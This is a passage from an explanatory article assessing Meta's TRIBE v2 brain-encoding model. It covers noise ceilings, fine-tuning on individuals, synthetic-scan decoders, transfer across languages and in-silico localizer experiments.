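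For HCP, whether the average includes the person being compared with it hardly affects the conclusion. If the median of 0.2 does include the person, v is about 28 and the model captures 19% of the common response instead of 18%, which is worth about six people instead of four to five. For NNDb it could matter a lot. Including people in their own average would raise their scores, so the mistake, if there is one, would make TRIBE v2 look worse by comparison.

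*RABBiT* reports, for three of the Narratives stories, how much a person's correlation with the group average changes when that person is included in the average. Inclusion makes little difference in the early auditory regions but a large difference in the higher language regions, which the paper interprets as a sign that people differ more in the language regions. That may be true, but noise alone would have a similar effect, because the weaker the common signal in a region, the more a person's correlation with the average depends on their own noise being in it.

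### Why the four datasets are hard to compare

Group size also affects the model's own score. The table below shows how large this effect would be if TRIBE v2 predicted the common response equally well in every dataset and all the datasets had the noise level estimated for HCP. The group sizes for Narratives and the English part of Le Petit Prince come from *RABBiT*.

| Group | People in the average | Noise ceiling | Expected R_group |
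|---|---|---|---|
| NNDb, typical film | about 9 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Narratives, smallest group in *RABBiT* | 18 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Le Petit Prince, English | 49 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Narratives, largest group in *RABBiT* | 82 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| HCP | 176 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The same quality of prediction could score anywhere from 0.23 to 0.40. The real ceilings for the first four rows are probably lower still, because those studies used weaker scanners than HCP did. A lower score on NNDb than on HCP would not be enough to show that TRIBE v2 handles full-length films worse than short clips, since a lower noise ceiling could also explain it. Telling the two explanations apart requires a noise ceiling for each dataset, which Meta could calculate from the recordings it has.

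### Where in the cortex the scores are high and low

For the people it was trained on, TRIBE v2 predicts responses to spoken stories best in the temporal cortex, which handles sound and much of language, and responses to video clips best in the visual cortex at the back of the head, as one would expect. Scores for films with dialogue are high in both regions. Scores in the deeper brain structures are a third to a half of those in the cortex. For new people, the paper shows coloured maps of the cortex but gives no figures for individual regions.

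*RABBiT* reports predictions close to chance in visual and motor regions for people who are only listening. This is unsurprising, since a story without pictures gives the visual cortex little to respond to. Predictions for the early visual areas are probably weak even for films, because information about position is lost.

A low score can mean that the model predicts a region badly, or that people share little response there to predict. The amount of shared response varies by region. In *RABBiT*'s tests on Narratives, one listener's signal correlated with the average of the others at about 0.27 in the primary auditory cortex. The correlation was about 0.10 in Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe, and about 0.03 in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes.

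With these values and a group of 24, the average size for four of the stories, the formula gives a v of roughly 9, 37 and 135, so the noise ceilings are about 0.85, 0.63 and 0.39. An R_group of 0.35 would be mediocre in the auditory cortex but close to the best possible in the orbitofrontal cortex. Raw score maps therefore understate how well the model predicts the frontal lobe. The first version of TRIBE came close to the ceiling in auditory and language areas even after correction for noise, but only for people it had trained on.

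Because of these differences, the average share of the common response that TRIBE v2 captures is probably somewhat above the estimated 18%, which assumes one noise level across the cortex. For example, if half of the regions scored 0.7 and the other half 0.1, squaring the average score of 0.4 would give 16%, but averaging the two squares, 49% and 1%, would give 25%. The model would still leave most of the common response unexplained, and its successes would be concentrated in the sensory and language regions.

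### What this means for planning a study

d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that TRIBE v2 "could readily be used for piloting naturalistic studies", meaning trial runs of experiments with films or stories. The estimate gives some support for this. Researchers often scan a handful of people before committing to a full study, and for the HCP clips the model matches the average of four to five people without any scanner time. That would be enough to compare several candidate clips and drop those that seem unlikely to activate the region of interest.

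But a pilot with real people has mostly random errors, which scanning 15 more people would reduce, whereas the model repeats the same errors on every run. The correlation doesn't reflect this difference. If the model misses the response to sarcasm, for instance, it will miss it in every clip, and a researcher who relied on the prediction might drop a good experiment. The comparison with four to five people is also an average over the whole cortex and an hour of film, so for a particular region or effect, the model's prediction could be as useful as scanning 20 people or of no use at all.

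## Can it predict the brain of a particular person?

TRIBE v2 can predict a particular person's brain activity only to a small extent without scans of that person. Such zero-shot predictions can capture only what the person's responses have in common with other people's. Meta improved its predictions for individuals by fine-tuning the model on up to an hour of each person's recordings. The published results don't show how much the model learned about each person and how much it learned about the study they took part in.

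### What one person's scan contains

d'Ascoli and colleagues compared the zero-shot predictions with each held-out person's own scan as well as with the group average. They plot the individual scores as dots in a chart, and their text gives ratios between models but no values. By the rough estimate for HCP, the correlation falls from about 0.4 against the group average to 0.09 against the median viewer's scan, which is less than 1% of that scan's variance.

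Much of this drop is due to noise, but some of it may come from the person's own way of responding to the film, which would recur if they watched it again. The signal then has three parts:

xᵢ = s + dᵢ + nᵢ

Here s is the response everyone shares, dᵢ is the reproducible difference between person i and everyone else, and nᵢ is noise. The HCP estimate lumped dᵢ and nᵢ together and gave them about 21 times the variance of s. If the three parts are independent and dᵢ has a variance of u, the highest correlation a perfect personal model could reach with that person's scan is

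√[ (1 + u) / 22 ]

A zero-shot model can't predict dᵢ, so its limit stays at √(1/22), or 0.21, whatever u is.

| Variance of the personal response (shared response = 1) | Limit for a perfect personal model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.37 |

The published figures don't show which row is closest to the truth. To find out, researchers would need scans of each person watching the same film more than once. The HCP recordings would allow a small version of this test, because some clips were repeated. *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 clip presentations per viewer but only 15 different clips.

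When people have seen the material only once, researchers estimate the ceiling from other people's scans. Maier and colleagues describe a method that trains a linear model to predict one person's scan from the scans of a growing number of other people, then extrapolates the result to an infinite number. Such estimates count any response unique to one person as noise, so a model fine-tuned on that person could in principle score above the estimated ceiling.

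### Fine-tuning on up to an hour of scans

To test fine-tuning, Meta split each held-out person's recordings in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. Judging by the dataset totals, the training half averaged about 14 minutes per person in Narratives, 30 in HCP, 48 in Le Petit Prince and 56 in NNDb. Meta trained the model for one pass through this data with the original training settings, and let all of TRIBE v2's own weights change, including those of the transformer.

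Each new person also needed an output map. Meta started from a compressed copy of the unseen-subject layer, which already predicts the average response. A full copy has 23.6 million weights, so the 321 people in Narratives would have needed 7.6 billion. To compress the layer, Meta used singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large table of numbers as a product of smaller ones, and kept the 128 strongest components.

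The result is a shared layer that reduces the 1,152 features to 128 numbers per second, and a personal map that turns those numbers into a value for each vertex. Only the maps differ between people. Each has 2.6 million weights, which brings the total for Narratives down to about 840 million. The maps all start out identical, so fine-tuning begins from a slightly simplified version of the average prediction and adjusts it for each person.

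Fine-tuning raised the encoding scores in all four held-out datasets, and d'Ascoli and colleagues report that each gain was statistically significant. The fine-tuned model scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on the same person.

That ratio makes TRIBE v2 look better than it should, because a linear model has to learn everything about a person from less than an hour of data, and encoding models of this kind usually get several hours. *RABBiT*, the paper on a rival model for speech, reports that after five minutes of data from a new listener, ordinary linear models predicted that listener's brain activity 9% to 30% worse than RABBiT's zero-shot prediction did. They needed 10 to 20 minutes of data to match it. It would be more useful to know how much the fine-tuned TRIBE v2 improves on its own zero-shot prediction, but the TRIBE v2 paper shows this only in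 the chart.

Outside researchers who want predictions for a particular person have to fine-tune the model themselves, even if that person is in Meta's training set. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* reports that the public model's predictions are exactly the same for all four Courtois NeuroMod participants.

### Did the model learn the person or the study?

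Recordings from one study share other things besides the people in them, such as the scanner, the way the researchers cleaned up the signal, and the film or story. A model could make better predictions by adapting to these without learning anything about an individual.

This matters more if Meta fine-tuned the model on a whole study at once, and two details suggest that it did. The paper describes a single new subject block with a slice for every person in the study. And half an hour of data from one HCP viewer contains only 18 non-overlapping windows of 100 seconds, enough for two training batches. Two updates would be very few for adapting a model this size, though overlapping windows would allow more.

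If the model did train on everyone together, how Meta chose the halves also matters. Suppose Ana's training half included a scene from Ben's test half. The model could then have learned how Ana responded to that scene and used this to predict Ben's response, which would raise its score for Ben even if it had learned nothing about his brain. For the original training, d'Ascoli and colleagues made sure that no film or story appeared on both sides of the split, but they don't say whether they did the same here.

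Testing each personal map on other people's scans would show more clearly whether the model can predict a particular person's brain. If the map fitted to Ana predicts her remaining scans better than it predicts Ben's, the model has learned something about Ana. If it predicts both equally well, the gain came from fitting the study as a whole rather than Ana in particular. The paper doesn't report such a test.

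The evidence from *RABBiT* is somewhat better. Its researchers, Omer Moussa and Mariya Toneva, froze almost the whole model and adjusted only about 115,000 weights for each new listener. For each of 19 people, they adjusted the model on between 5 and 40 minutes from the start of a 56-minute story, then tested it on the last ten minutes. The test segment was the same for everyone, so the model couldn't learn it from another listener.

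The scores rose by an average of 21% with 5 minutes of data, 31% with 10 and 56% with 40. The absolute changes are small. In the language regions, five minutes of data raised the correlation from about 0.14 to about 0.15. The average percentages are probably higher than that because they include regions where the initial score is close to zero, so even a small gain is a large percentage.

The largest gains were in the higher language regions, where listeners' responses differ most, as one would expect if the model were learning about individuals. Moussa and Toneva conclude that the differences between people have a structure that a model can learn and are not just noise. Some of the gain could still come from the model adapting to the story and its narrator, since it was adjusted and tested on data from the same recording session. Moussa and Toneva did not fine-tune TRIBE v2 for comparison,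 so there is no direct evidence on which of the two models adapts better to a new person.

### Adding the person's latest scans

Zhao and colleagues tried another way to give a model information about a person. They gave some models the person's eight most recent brain images along with the film, without training on that person. They trained on 107 HCP viewers and tested on 32 others who had watched the same clips. One comparison model used the TRIBE v2 architecture, trained from scratch, and received only the film.

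The film-only models predicted little or no variation between viewers in how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, but the models with access to recent scans did predict it. When new scans arrived at least once every four images, three of these models also predicted the signal more accurately than every film-only model, including TRIBE v2.

This success is partly trivial because the blood signal changes slowly. If a region's signal is high now, it will usually still be high two seconds later. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this with simulated brains. When they slowed the blood response and left the nerve activity unchanged, predictions from recent scans generally stayed accurate for longer.

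With 32 seconds between updates, adding recent scans to a linear model raised its correlation by about 0.04 in two networks involved in attention, memory and thinking about other people, but by only about 0.02 in the visual network. Across the cortex, the gain was larger in regions where viewers' responses differed more. So a model given only the film misses more of the signal in those regions. Recent scans can help recover some of it, but only while the person is in the scanner, so the method can't be used to plan an experiment in advance.

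### Training a decoder on average brains

A June 2026 Meta study by Benchetrit and colleagues gives a more practical measure of how informative the average prediction is about individuals. They used TRIBE v2 to help train decoders that identify the photograph a person is looking at. Good decoders normally need thousands of scans from the same person, but they replaced some of these scans with TRIBE v2's predictions, without fine-tuning the model on the people involved.

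The researchers had TRIBE v2 predict a participant's brain responses to photographs that the participant had never seen. They then trained a decoder on a mix of that participant's real scans and these synthetic ones. Given a brain image, the decoder predicts the 384 numbers that DINOv2 uses to describe the photograph. DINOv2 is a different vision model from the one inside TRIBE v2, which makes it less likely that the two share the same quirks. They tested the decoder only on real scans and counted how often the correct photograph was among the ten best matches.

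The study covered four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) and four from BOLD5000, two datasets that TRIBE v2 had not trained on. It compared a simple linear decoder (ridge regression) with a small neural network.

| | NSD | BOLD5000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner strength | 7 tesla | 3 tesla |
| Real training data per person | about 10 hours | about 13 hours |
| Photographs in the test | 1,000 | 112 |
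| Top-ten accuracy by chance | 1% | 9% |
| Real data needed for 90% of full-data accuracy, with synthetic scans added (linear decoder) | 5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Real data needed to match full-data accuracy, with synthetic scans added (linear decoder) | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| Linear decoder trained on synthetic scans alone | at chance | slightly above chance |
| Neural network trained on synthetic scans alone | above chance | above chance |

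Adding synthetic scans raised accuracy by up to 68% over the same amount of real data alone. The linear decoder improved most when it had only a tenth of the real scans and eight synthetic scans for each real one. For NSD, the savings in scanner time are smaller than they look, because participants saw each photograph three times and Benchetrit and colleagues kept only one of the three scans. A laboratory that used all three would start from a stronger baseline.

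Even meaningless extra training data can help a decoder, because noise can stop it from relying too heavily on accidents in a small sample, an effect called regularisation. To check for this, the researchers replaced the synthetic scans with random noise in one test and assigned them to the wrong photographs in another. Both versions did worse than the correctly matched scans. The advantage over mismatched scans, averaged over different amounts of real data, was positive for all eight people and both decoders. It ranged from 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points on NSD and from 3.0 to 10.9 on BOLD5000, depending on the decoder and the number of synthetic scans.

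So the average prediction for a photograph contains information about how a particular stranger's brain responds to it. The most direct evidence is that the neural network, when trained only on predictions for an average brain, could still identify photographs from a real person's scans more often than chance.

The linear decoder's failure on NSD doesn't contradict this, because the neural network succeeded with the same kind of synthetic data, but it does show that the information is hard to use. One possible reason is that the synthetic scans contain no noise, so a decoder trained only on them can learn to rely on differences between responses that are too small to detect in a noisy real scan. Another is that brain layouts vary between people, so a linear decoder fitted to the average layout may read a signal from slightly the wrong place.

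The benefit of adding synthetic scans levelled off or shrank beyond about eight per real scan for the linear decoder and about four for the neural network. With 16, the linear decoder's errors became larger on average and less consistent between runs. Benchetrit and colleagues think the mismatch between the average brain and the real person does more harm as more synthetic scans are added. The best mixture also varied from person to person, as one would expect if some people's responses are closer to the average than others'.

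The team found a similar pattern when it trained a third decoder to reconstruct the photographs. Even when this decoder had all the real NSD scans that the other decoders used, adding one synthetic scan per real scan improved seven of eight quality measures for all four people. Adding two per real scan gave a smaller improvement on average.

The study didn't test whether real scans from other people would have helped as much as the synthetic ones. So it shows that an average brain is useful for decoding an individual one, but not that TRIBE v2 is the best source of that average.

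### Who the volunteers were

Meta says the 720 sets of recordings came from healthy volunteers. It hopes the model will speed up "breakthroughs in the treatment of neurological disorders", but in the paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the model as limited to "a static, adult brain state". They say it does not yet account for brain development, illness or the diversity of the world's population.

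No test of TRIBE v2 on children or patients seems to have been published since its release. There is a little more evidence on people outside Western countries, because the Le Petit Prince dataset includes Chinese listeners, but the paper gives no separate score for them.

A test on patients would also be hard to interpret. TRIBE v2 assumes the usual five-second delay in the blood signal, but ageing and disease can change how blood vessels respond. If the model predicted stroke patients' brain activity poorly, their brains might be processing the film differently, or their blood vessels might be responding more slowly. Researchers would have to measure the delay in each group to tell these explanations apart.

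The model ignores listeners' expectations as well as their health and age. For one of the stories in Narratives, the experimenters told some listeners beforehand that a wife was being unfaithful and told the others that her husband was paranoid. Everyone then heard the same recording. TRIBE v2 gets only the recording, so it makes the same prediction for both groups, even if they understood the story differently.

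## Does it work in languages it was not trained on?

It probably does to some extent, but nobody seems to have published a score that shows it. In its announcement, Meta promised zero-shot predictions for new languages, but the paper's abstract mentions only new stimuli, tasks and people. The test data include people who listened to French and Mandarin, though their results are pooled with those of English listeners. Studies of other models on the same listeners suggest TRIBE v2 should do fairly well in French and worse in Mandarin.

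### One result for three languages

The test data are the Le Petit Prince recordings, in which each person listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. The details of the three groups come from *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) and *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026).

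| Language | Listeners | Audiobook | Recorded at | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49 | 94 minutes | Cornell University | GE, 3 tesla |
| Mandarin | 35 | 99 minutes | Jiangsu Normal University | GE, 3 tesla |
| French | 28 | 97 minutes | NeuroSpin | Siemens, 3 tesla |

d'Ascoli and colleagues list 112 listeners and 4.8 hours of audio for this dataset. Those figures match the three groups and the three audiobooks together, so Meta did run the model on French and Mandarin. But the paper treats the recordings as one dataset and gives no score by language in its text, captions or appendix.

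A score averaged over all 112 listeners doesn't show how well the model did in each language. An average of 0.25 (an invented figure) could mean that the model scored 0.25 in every language; 0.35 in English and 0.17 in both French and Mandarin; or 0.36 in both English and French and zero in Mandarin.

The published result does make one possibility unlikely. On this dataset, as on the others, TRIBE v2 matched the group average better than most individual listeners did. If it had scored zero in both French and Mandarin, its English score would have had to be at least 2.3 times that of a typical listener for the pooled score to come out ahead. Its largest lead on any dataset, HCP, was about two-fold. So the model probably picks up something in at least one of the two new languages. Complete failure in Mandarin alone is harder to rule out, because the model would then have needed only about 1.5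 times a typical listener's score in English and French. (Both calculations assume that Meta weighted the three groups by size and that typical listeners score about the same in each.)

Even separate scores would need to be compared carefully, because smaller groups have lower noise ceilings. At the noise level estimated for HCP, the ceilings would be about 0.83 for the English group, 0.79 for the Mandarin and 0.75 for the French. A model that predicted all three equally well would score about 10% lower in French than in English.

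Meta's other tests leave this question open. Its simulated language experiments used sentences that were originally in French, but Meta translated them into English before giving them to the model, so the results can't show whether it handles French.

All the speech in the training data is in English, too. The paper doesn't give the participants' native languages. The *Friends* recordings come from a team in Montreal, where many people speak both French and English, so some of the four participants may know French. The model couldn't have learned any French from them, though, because they watched everything in English.

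### How a model trained on English could predict other listeners

TRIBE v2 could predict a Mandarin listener's brain activity in several ways, some of which require no understanding of the language.

The simplest way the model could work in a new language is through sound. The auditory cortex responds to changes in loudness, pitch and rhythm whether or not the listener understands the words. If the model learned from English stories how this region responds to a raised voice or a pause, much of that should carry over to an audiobook in any language. It may carry over less well to Mandarin than to French, because the pitch of a syllable can change a word's meaning in Mandarin.

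The text input can also help predict brain activity because it contains the timing of the words. The summed numbers for each half-second tend to grow when the narrator speaks quickly and drop to zero in a pause, even if the text encoder captures nothing about what the Mandarin words mean. A good prediction from text alone therefore doesn't prove that the model uses meaning.

To use meaning, the model needs two things. First, the text encoder must represent a French or Mandarin sentence much like its English translation. TRIBE v2's own layers were trained only on the numbers Llama 3.2 produces for English. They can treat "le renard" like "the fox" if Llama produces similar numbers for both, but the prediction will be wrong if the numbers are very different.

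Second, the listeners' brains must respond similarly to the same meaning. If Mandarin speakers processed stories in different brain areas or at different moments from English speakers, even an encoder that represented the same meaning identically in both languages wouldn't help.

The encoders meet the first condition better for French than for Mandarin. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.2 lists eight officially supported languages, including French but not Chinese, although the model was also trained on text in other languages. The sound encoder, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, was trained on 4.5 million hours of speech in more than 143 languages. French and Mandarin are therefore new only to the part of TRIBE v2 trained on brain recordings.

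### Telling sound from meaning

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations using the existing recordings. For the Mandarin group, they could replace the text encoder's numbers for each word with those for a randomly chosen word, without changing the timing. If the score barely changed, the model would be relying on sound and word timing. If the score fell, especially in the language regions of the temporal and frontal lobes, the model would be using something about the words themselves.

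Researchers could also replace the Mandarin transcript with an English translation, timing each phrase to when the Mandarin listeners heard it. A higher score with the translation would show that Llama's poor processing of Mandarin had lowered the original score, and that the listeners' brains are similar enough for the model to predict their activity. If the score were low with both texts, the cause would more likely be a difference in the listeners.

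A third test would compare native speakers with people who heard the Mandarin audiobook without knowing the language, which would require new recordings. TRIBE v2 would make the same prediction for both groups. If the model used only sound, its prediction should match both groups about equally well, but if it used meaning, the prediction should match the native speakers better. People who can't follow a story also pay less attention to it, so this test would work best in regions that respond to speech regardless of attention.

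Nobody seems to have run any of these tests on TRIBE v2. The closest evidence comes from studies that used simpler models on the same 112 people.

### Fitting a model on one language and testing it on another

Guo, Wu and Yiu fed the text of the audiobooks to existing language models and fitted a linear model to predict each listener's brain activity from the resulting numbers. They then took the linear models fitted to listeners of one language and tested them on listeners of another. They processed the text with XLM-R, a language model trained on many languages.

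The table compares each result with the score of a model fitted directly on the test language. All scores are average correlations with individual listeners' signals in the brain's language regions.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Score | Score when fitted on the test language | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 0.151 | 0.197 | 77% |
| English | Mandarin | 0.109 | 0.191 | 57% |
| French | English | 0.138 | 0.208 | 66% |
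| French | Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.191 | 51% |
| Mandarin | English | 0.118 | 0.208 | 57% |
| Mandarin | French | 0.102 | 0.197 | 52% |

(The percentages in the paper differ slightly, with 73% for English to French and 53% for Mandarin to French, because Guo, Wu and Yiu divide some scores by the English result and others by the result for the language the model was fitted on.)

All six scores were well above chance, but the losses are larger when measured as variance explained. A model fitted on English listeners explains about 59% as much variance in French listeners as a model fitted on French listeners does. For Mandarin, the equivalent figure is only about 33%.

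Part of this loss may not be due to language. The scores in the fourth column appear to come from models fitted and tested on the same person, while the transfer scores involve different people and a different scanner, so some of the drop would probably also appear between two groups of English listeners. The loss could also be understated, because everyone heard the same book. If the researchers tested the model on chapters it had already been fitted on in the other language, it could have learned the scenes. They don't say whether they prevented this.

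The choice of language model made a large difference. Guo, Wu and Yiu replaced XLM-R with LLaMA-2, an earlier model from the same family as TRIBE v2's text encoder. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English. With LLaMA-2, the model fitted on English listeners reached 85% of the noise ceiling for English listeners, 52% for French listeners and 31% for Mandarin listeners. With XLM-R, it reached 62% for French and 47% for Mandarin.

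Most of that difference comes from how well LLaMA-2 represents the languages, rather than from the move between groups of listeners. Even when the researchers fitted the LLaMA-2 version directly on Mandarin listeners, it reached only 50% of the ceiling. Moving to a new group of listeners lowered the score by a similar proportion with either language model. In Mandarin, the version fitted on English reached 62% of the score of the version fitted on Mandarin with LLaMA-2, and 57% with XLM-R. For French, the figures were 74% and 77%.

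A comparison with Baichuan2 supports this explanation. Baichuan2 has the same architecture and size as LLaMA-2, but about 55% of its training text is Chinese. Guo, Wu and Yiu fitted and tested both on each language separately:

| Language model | English | French | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 (mostly English) | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| Baichuan2 (mostly Chinese) | 59% | 54% | 85% |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 83% | 81% | 82% |

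*Share of the noise ceiling reached in the language regions*

Baichuan2 did as well on Mandarin listeners as LLaMA-2 did on English listeners, so Mandarin listeners' brain activity is not simply harder to predict. Performance depends most on which languages the text model handles well.

TRIBE v2's text encoder is newer and more multilingual than LLaMA-2, so it should do better than LLaMA-2 in French and Mandarin, though it isn't clear by how much. TRIBE v2 also receives the audiobook's sound as input, which none of these text models did. That should reduce the gap between languages, mainly in the auditory cortex.

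The gap would probably be widest in the frontal lobe. Between English and Mandarin, LLaMA-2's share of the ceiling fell from 80% to 32% in the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, but only from 91% to 59% in the posterior temporal lobe. Guo, Wu and Yiu suggest that the frontal region is more involved in grammar, which varies more between languages than meaning does. They also point out that the region's weaker signal could produce the same pattern. With only three languages, they can't confidently separate the effect of grammar from that of the training text, and they estimate they would need at least ten.

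The exact percentages need replication as well. In the default mode network, a set of regions involved in following a story, Guo, Wu and Yiu report an average correlation of 0.11 with XLM-R. Yang and colleagues analysed the same recordings with mBERT, another multilingual model, and found no more than 0.038 there. The two teams cleaned the data and divided up the brain differently, but the gap is large for the same listeners and story.

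### Do brains respond to meaning in the same way across languages?

Evidence that brains respond similarly to the same content in different languages predates current language models. Honey and colleagues (2012) scanned Russian speakers listening to a Russian story and English speakers listening to its English translation. The two groups' responses rose and fell together in much of the temporal, parietal and frontal cortex, starting just outside the early auditory areas. They were nearly as similar between the groups as within each group. Because the sounds were different, the similarity must have come mostly from the content of the story.

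Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2022) extended the evidence to 45 languages from 12 families and found that speakers of all of them use much the same regions of the left frontal and temporal lobes. This overlap is necessary for TRIBE v2's predictions to transfer to a new language, but not sufficient, because the same region could be active in two people and still respond to different moments of a story.

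In *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain* (2025), De Varda and colleagues combined brain recordings from speakers of 21 languages with 20 multilingual language models. Models fitted on some of the languages predicted brain activity in others, even when the languages belonged to different families. This is the kind of zero-shot transfer Meta claims for TRIBE v2, tested across many more languages than the Le Petit Prince recordings contain. But as Guo, Wu and Yiu note, part of the study had only two or three people per language and about four and a half minutes of material. All the language models were multilingual, so the study doesn't show what would happen with one trained mostly on English.

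The largest study works in the opposite direction, reconstructing text from brain activity. In *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 227 people, including the 112 Le Petit Prince listeners. They trained a decoder on people listening to one language, then used it to reconstruct what people listening to another language had heard. In all six pairings of training and test language among English, French and Mandarin, the reconstructed text was closer in meaning to the real text than text generated without brain data.

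Beating text generated without brain data is a weak test, because a decoder can pass it without translating accurately. Two further tests are more informative. In one, the researchers applied the decoder trained on Mandarin listeners to a separate group of 97 native French speakers, who had heard 12 passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in French, each about 18 seconds long. Of these, 79 had also heard passages in English. In both languages, the decoder was better than an untrained network at picking out the right passage. It had not been trained on these people, this book or any data from this study, so the conditions were close to those in which Meta tests TRIBE v2.

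The other test used six bilingual people who read stories in Mandarin and in English. Decoders trained on one language again beat the baseline in the other. Because these people read silently, the decoders couldn't have relied on the sound of a narrator's voice. But the data for both languages came from the same brain, so this result is weaker evidence of transfer between people.

Guo, Hu and colleagues also compared brain responses across languages directly, without a language model. They chose 24 sentences from each of the nine parts of *The Little Prince* and measured how much the brain's responses to each pair of sentences differed. Pairs that produced very different responses in English listeners tended to do so in French and Mandarin listeners too. So at least some of the similarity across languages comes from the brains, not only from the multilingual model that the decoder uses.

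This similarity was strongest in association cortex, which combines information from many sources, and weakest in regions that handle sensation and movement. The researchers also predicted brain activity from text, as TRIBE v2 does, and their predictions for listeners of another language were best in the regions with the greatest similarity. If transfer between languages depended only on sound, the predictions should have been best in the early auditory areas.

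### How much of this is meaning?

Other results fit less well with an explanation based on meaning. When Yang and colleagues predicted brain activity from the text of the audiobooks, scores were highest in the primary auditory cortex in all three languages. This region mainly processes sound, and the model received no sound. The most likely reason for the high scores is that the text input contained the timing of the words. As in TRIBE v2, a burst of words produced a stronger input than a pause.

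They also replaced mBERT with FastText, which gives each word the same numbers in every sentence, and FastText predicted brain activity at least as well as mBERT. So the information that carries over between languages in such models may be largely about individual words and when they occur. *The Little Prince* has simple sentences and a straightforward plot, so context might matter more in a more demanding text.

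Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, studied which parts of a language model matter for these predictions, using six models and the same 112 listeners. In each model, they identified the weights important in all three languages, set about 1% of them to zero and measured how well the damaged model predicted brain activity. The average correlation fell by 60%.

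They then did the same with weights that were especially important for one language. This had smaller effects, mostly on listeners of that language. Damaging the English weights also affected French more than Mandarin, and damaging the French weights affected English more than Mandarin. This fits a model that uses shared weights to handle most of each language, which TRIBE v2 would need for its English training to be useful in other languages.

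But the damage to the shared weights was severe. In one of the six models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from under 7 to almost 3.8 million. That model can no longer predict text at all, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in brain prediction could partly reflect this breakdown. A model this badly damaged can't process the story as a whole, so the 40% of the correlation that remained probably comes from word timing and whatever information about individual words survived.

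Results from silent reading and from direct comparisons of brains suggest that meaning transfers between languages. But a fair amount of any model's score in a new language could come from sources simpler than meaning, so a good overall score for TRIBE v2 in Mandarin would not be enough to show that it predicts how Mandarin speakers respond to what a story means.

### Using the model in another language

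For a laboratory in Paris or Beijing, the safest approach is currently to translate the material into English first, as Meta did in its simulated experiments. The model then gets the kind of text it was trained on, and the laboratory has to assume only that brains are similar across speakers of different languages. But translation changes the sound, word order and timing, so this approach works better for single sentences than for an audiobook or a film. It also can't be used to study features specific to the original language, such as tone in Mandarin.

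Another option is to fine-tune the model on some local recordings. A similar approach helped the decoder built by Guo, Hu and colleagues. When they had recordings for only some of the stories in the target language, training on the other two languages first gave better results than training on the target language alone. This held for every amount of data they tried, from two stories to six. Nobody seems to have tried the same with TRIBE v2, although Meta fine-tuned it on the Le Petit Prince listeners and could check whether the French and Mandarin groups gained more than the English one.

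## Does it reproduce classic experiments it was never trained on?

When d'Ascoli and colleagues used TRIBE v2 to rerun nine well-known comparisons from vision and language research, the location of the predicted activity largely matched scans of real volunteers. The evidence is strongest for pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters. It is weaker for language, because most of the material Meta gave the model differed from what the volunteers had read or watched.

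### What a new task is

In most brain experiments, volunteers also follow an instruction, such as pressing a button when a picture repeats. TRIBE v2 doesn't receive this instruction, so to the model a new task is only a new kind of sequence of pictures, sounds or words.

Meta took its tasks from Individual Brain Charting (IBC), a French project that scans the same few people again and again while they do different things. *Individual Brain Charting, a high-resolution fMRI dataset for cognitive mapping* (Pinho, Amadon and colleagues, 2018) described the first release, which had 12 participants. EBRAINS, the platform that hosts the data, says in its announcement *Individual Brain Charting* that the collection now has 67 tasks and 530 contrasts (comparisons between conditions). Many of the participants have spent close to 40 hours in the scanner. EBRAINS recommends the data for checking how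 well AI models of the brain handle different tasks.

Some of these tasks depend on instructions, which the model doesn't receive. In one, described in Individual Brain Charting's *All tasks*, volunteers look at photographs of hands and decide either whether each is a left or a right hand, or whether the palm or the back is showing. The photographs are the same for both decisions, so TRIBE v2 would predict the same activity, and the predicted contrast would be zero everywhere.

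Most of the tasks Meta chose also gave the volunteers something to do. In the two picture tasks, they pressed a button when a picture reappeared as its mirror image or when they saw a fruit. This matters less here because the instruction was the same for faces and houses, so its effect should largely cancel out when researchers compare the two.

### Finding the face area without a scanner

A localizer is a standard experiment for finding a specialised area of the brain. To find the area for faces, for example, researchers show people pictures of faces and of other things, then look for places in the cortex that respond more to the faces.

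d'Ascoli and colleagues did this in silico, meaning on the model instead of on volunteers, with the pictures from two IBC tasks called FaceBody and Visu. They turned each picture into a one-second video in which nothing moves, and gave the model one every eight seconds in random order. The video encoder works on the preceding four seconds at a time, so a picture never fills more than about 16 of its 64 frames. The unseen-subject layer then predicted the response of the average brain.

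The predicted activity rose in the ventral visual stream, a pathway along the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. It peaked five seconds after the picture appeared, as it would in a real brain. The match is only weak evidence that the model learned the timing, because before training Meta had shifted the recordings by five seconds. A model that reacted to its input instantly would also peak at five seconds.

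The last step is a subtraction. For each vertex v, the methods section of the paper gives the contrast for faces as:

contrast(v) = mean response to faces at 5 seconds − mean response to the other categories at 5 seconds

Suppose the model predicts a response of 0.4 to both faces and other pictures at a vertex in the early visual cortex. The contrast there is zero, even though the vertex responds strongly to faces. A vertex with a response of 0.3 to faces and 0.1 to other pictures has a contrast of 0.2, so it stands out on the map.

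The model's 100-second window covers 12 or 13 pictures, so the predicted response to a face may also contain traces of the pictures before it, such as a house. Showing the pictures in random order should spread these traces evenly across the categories.

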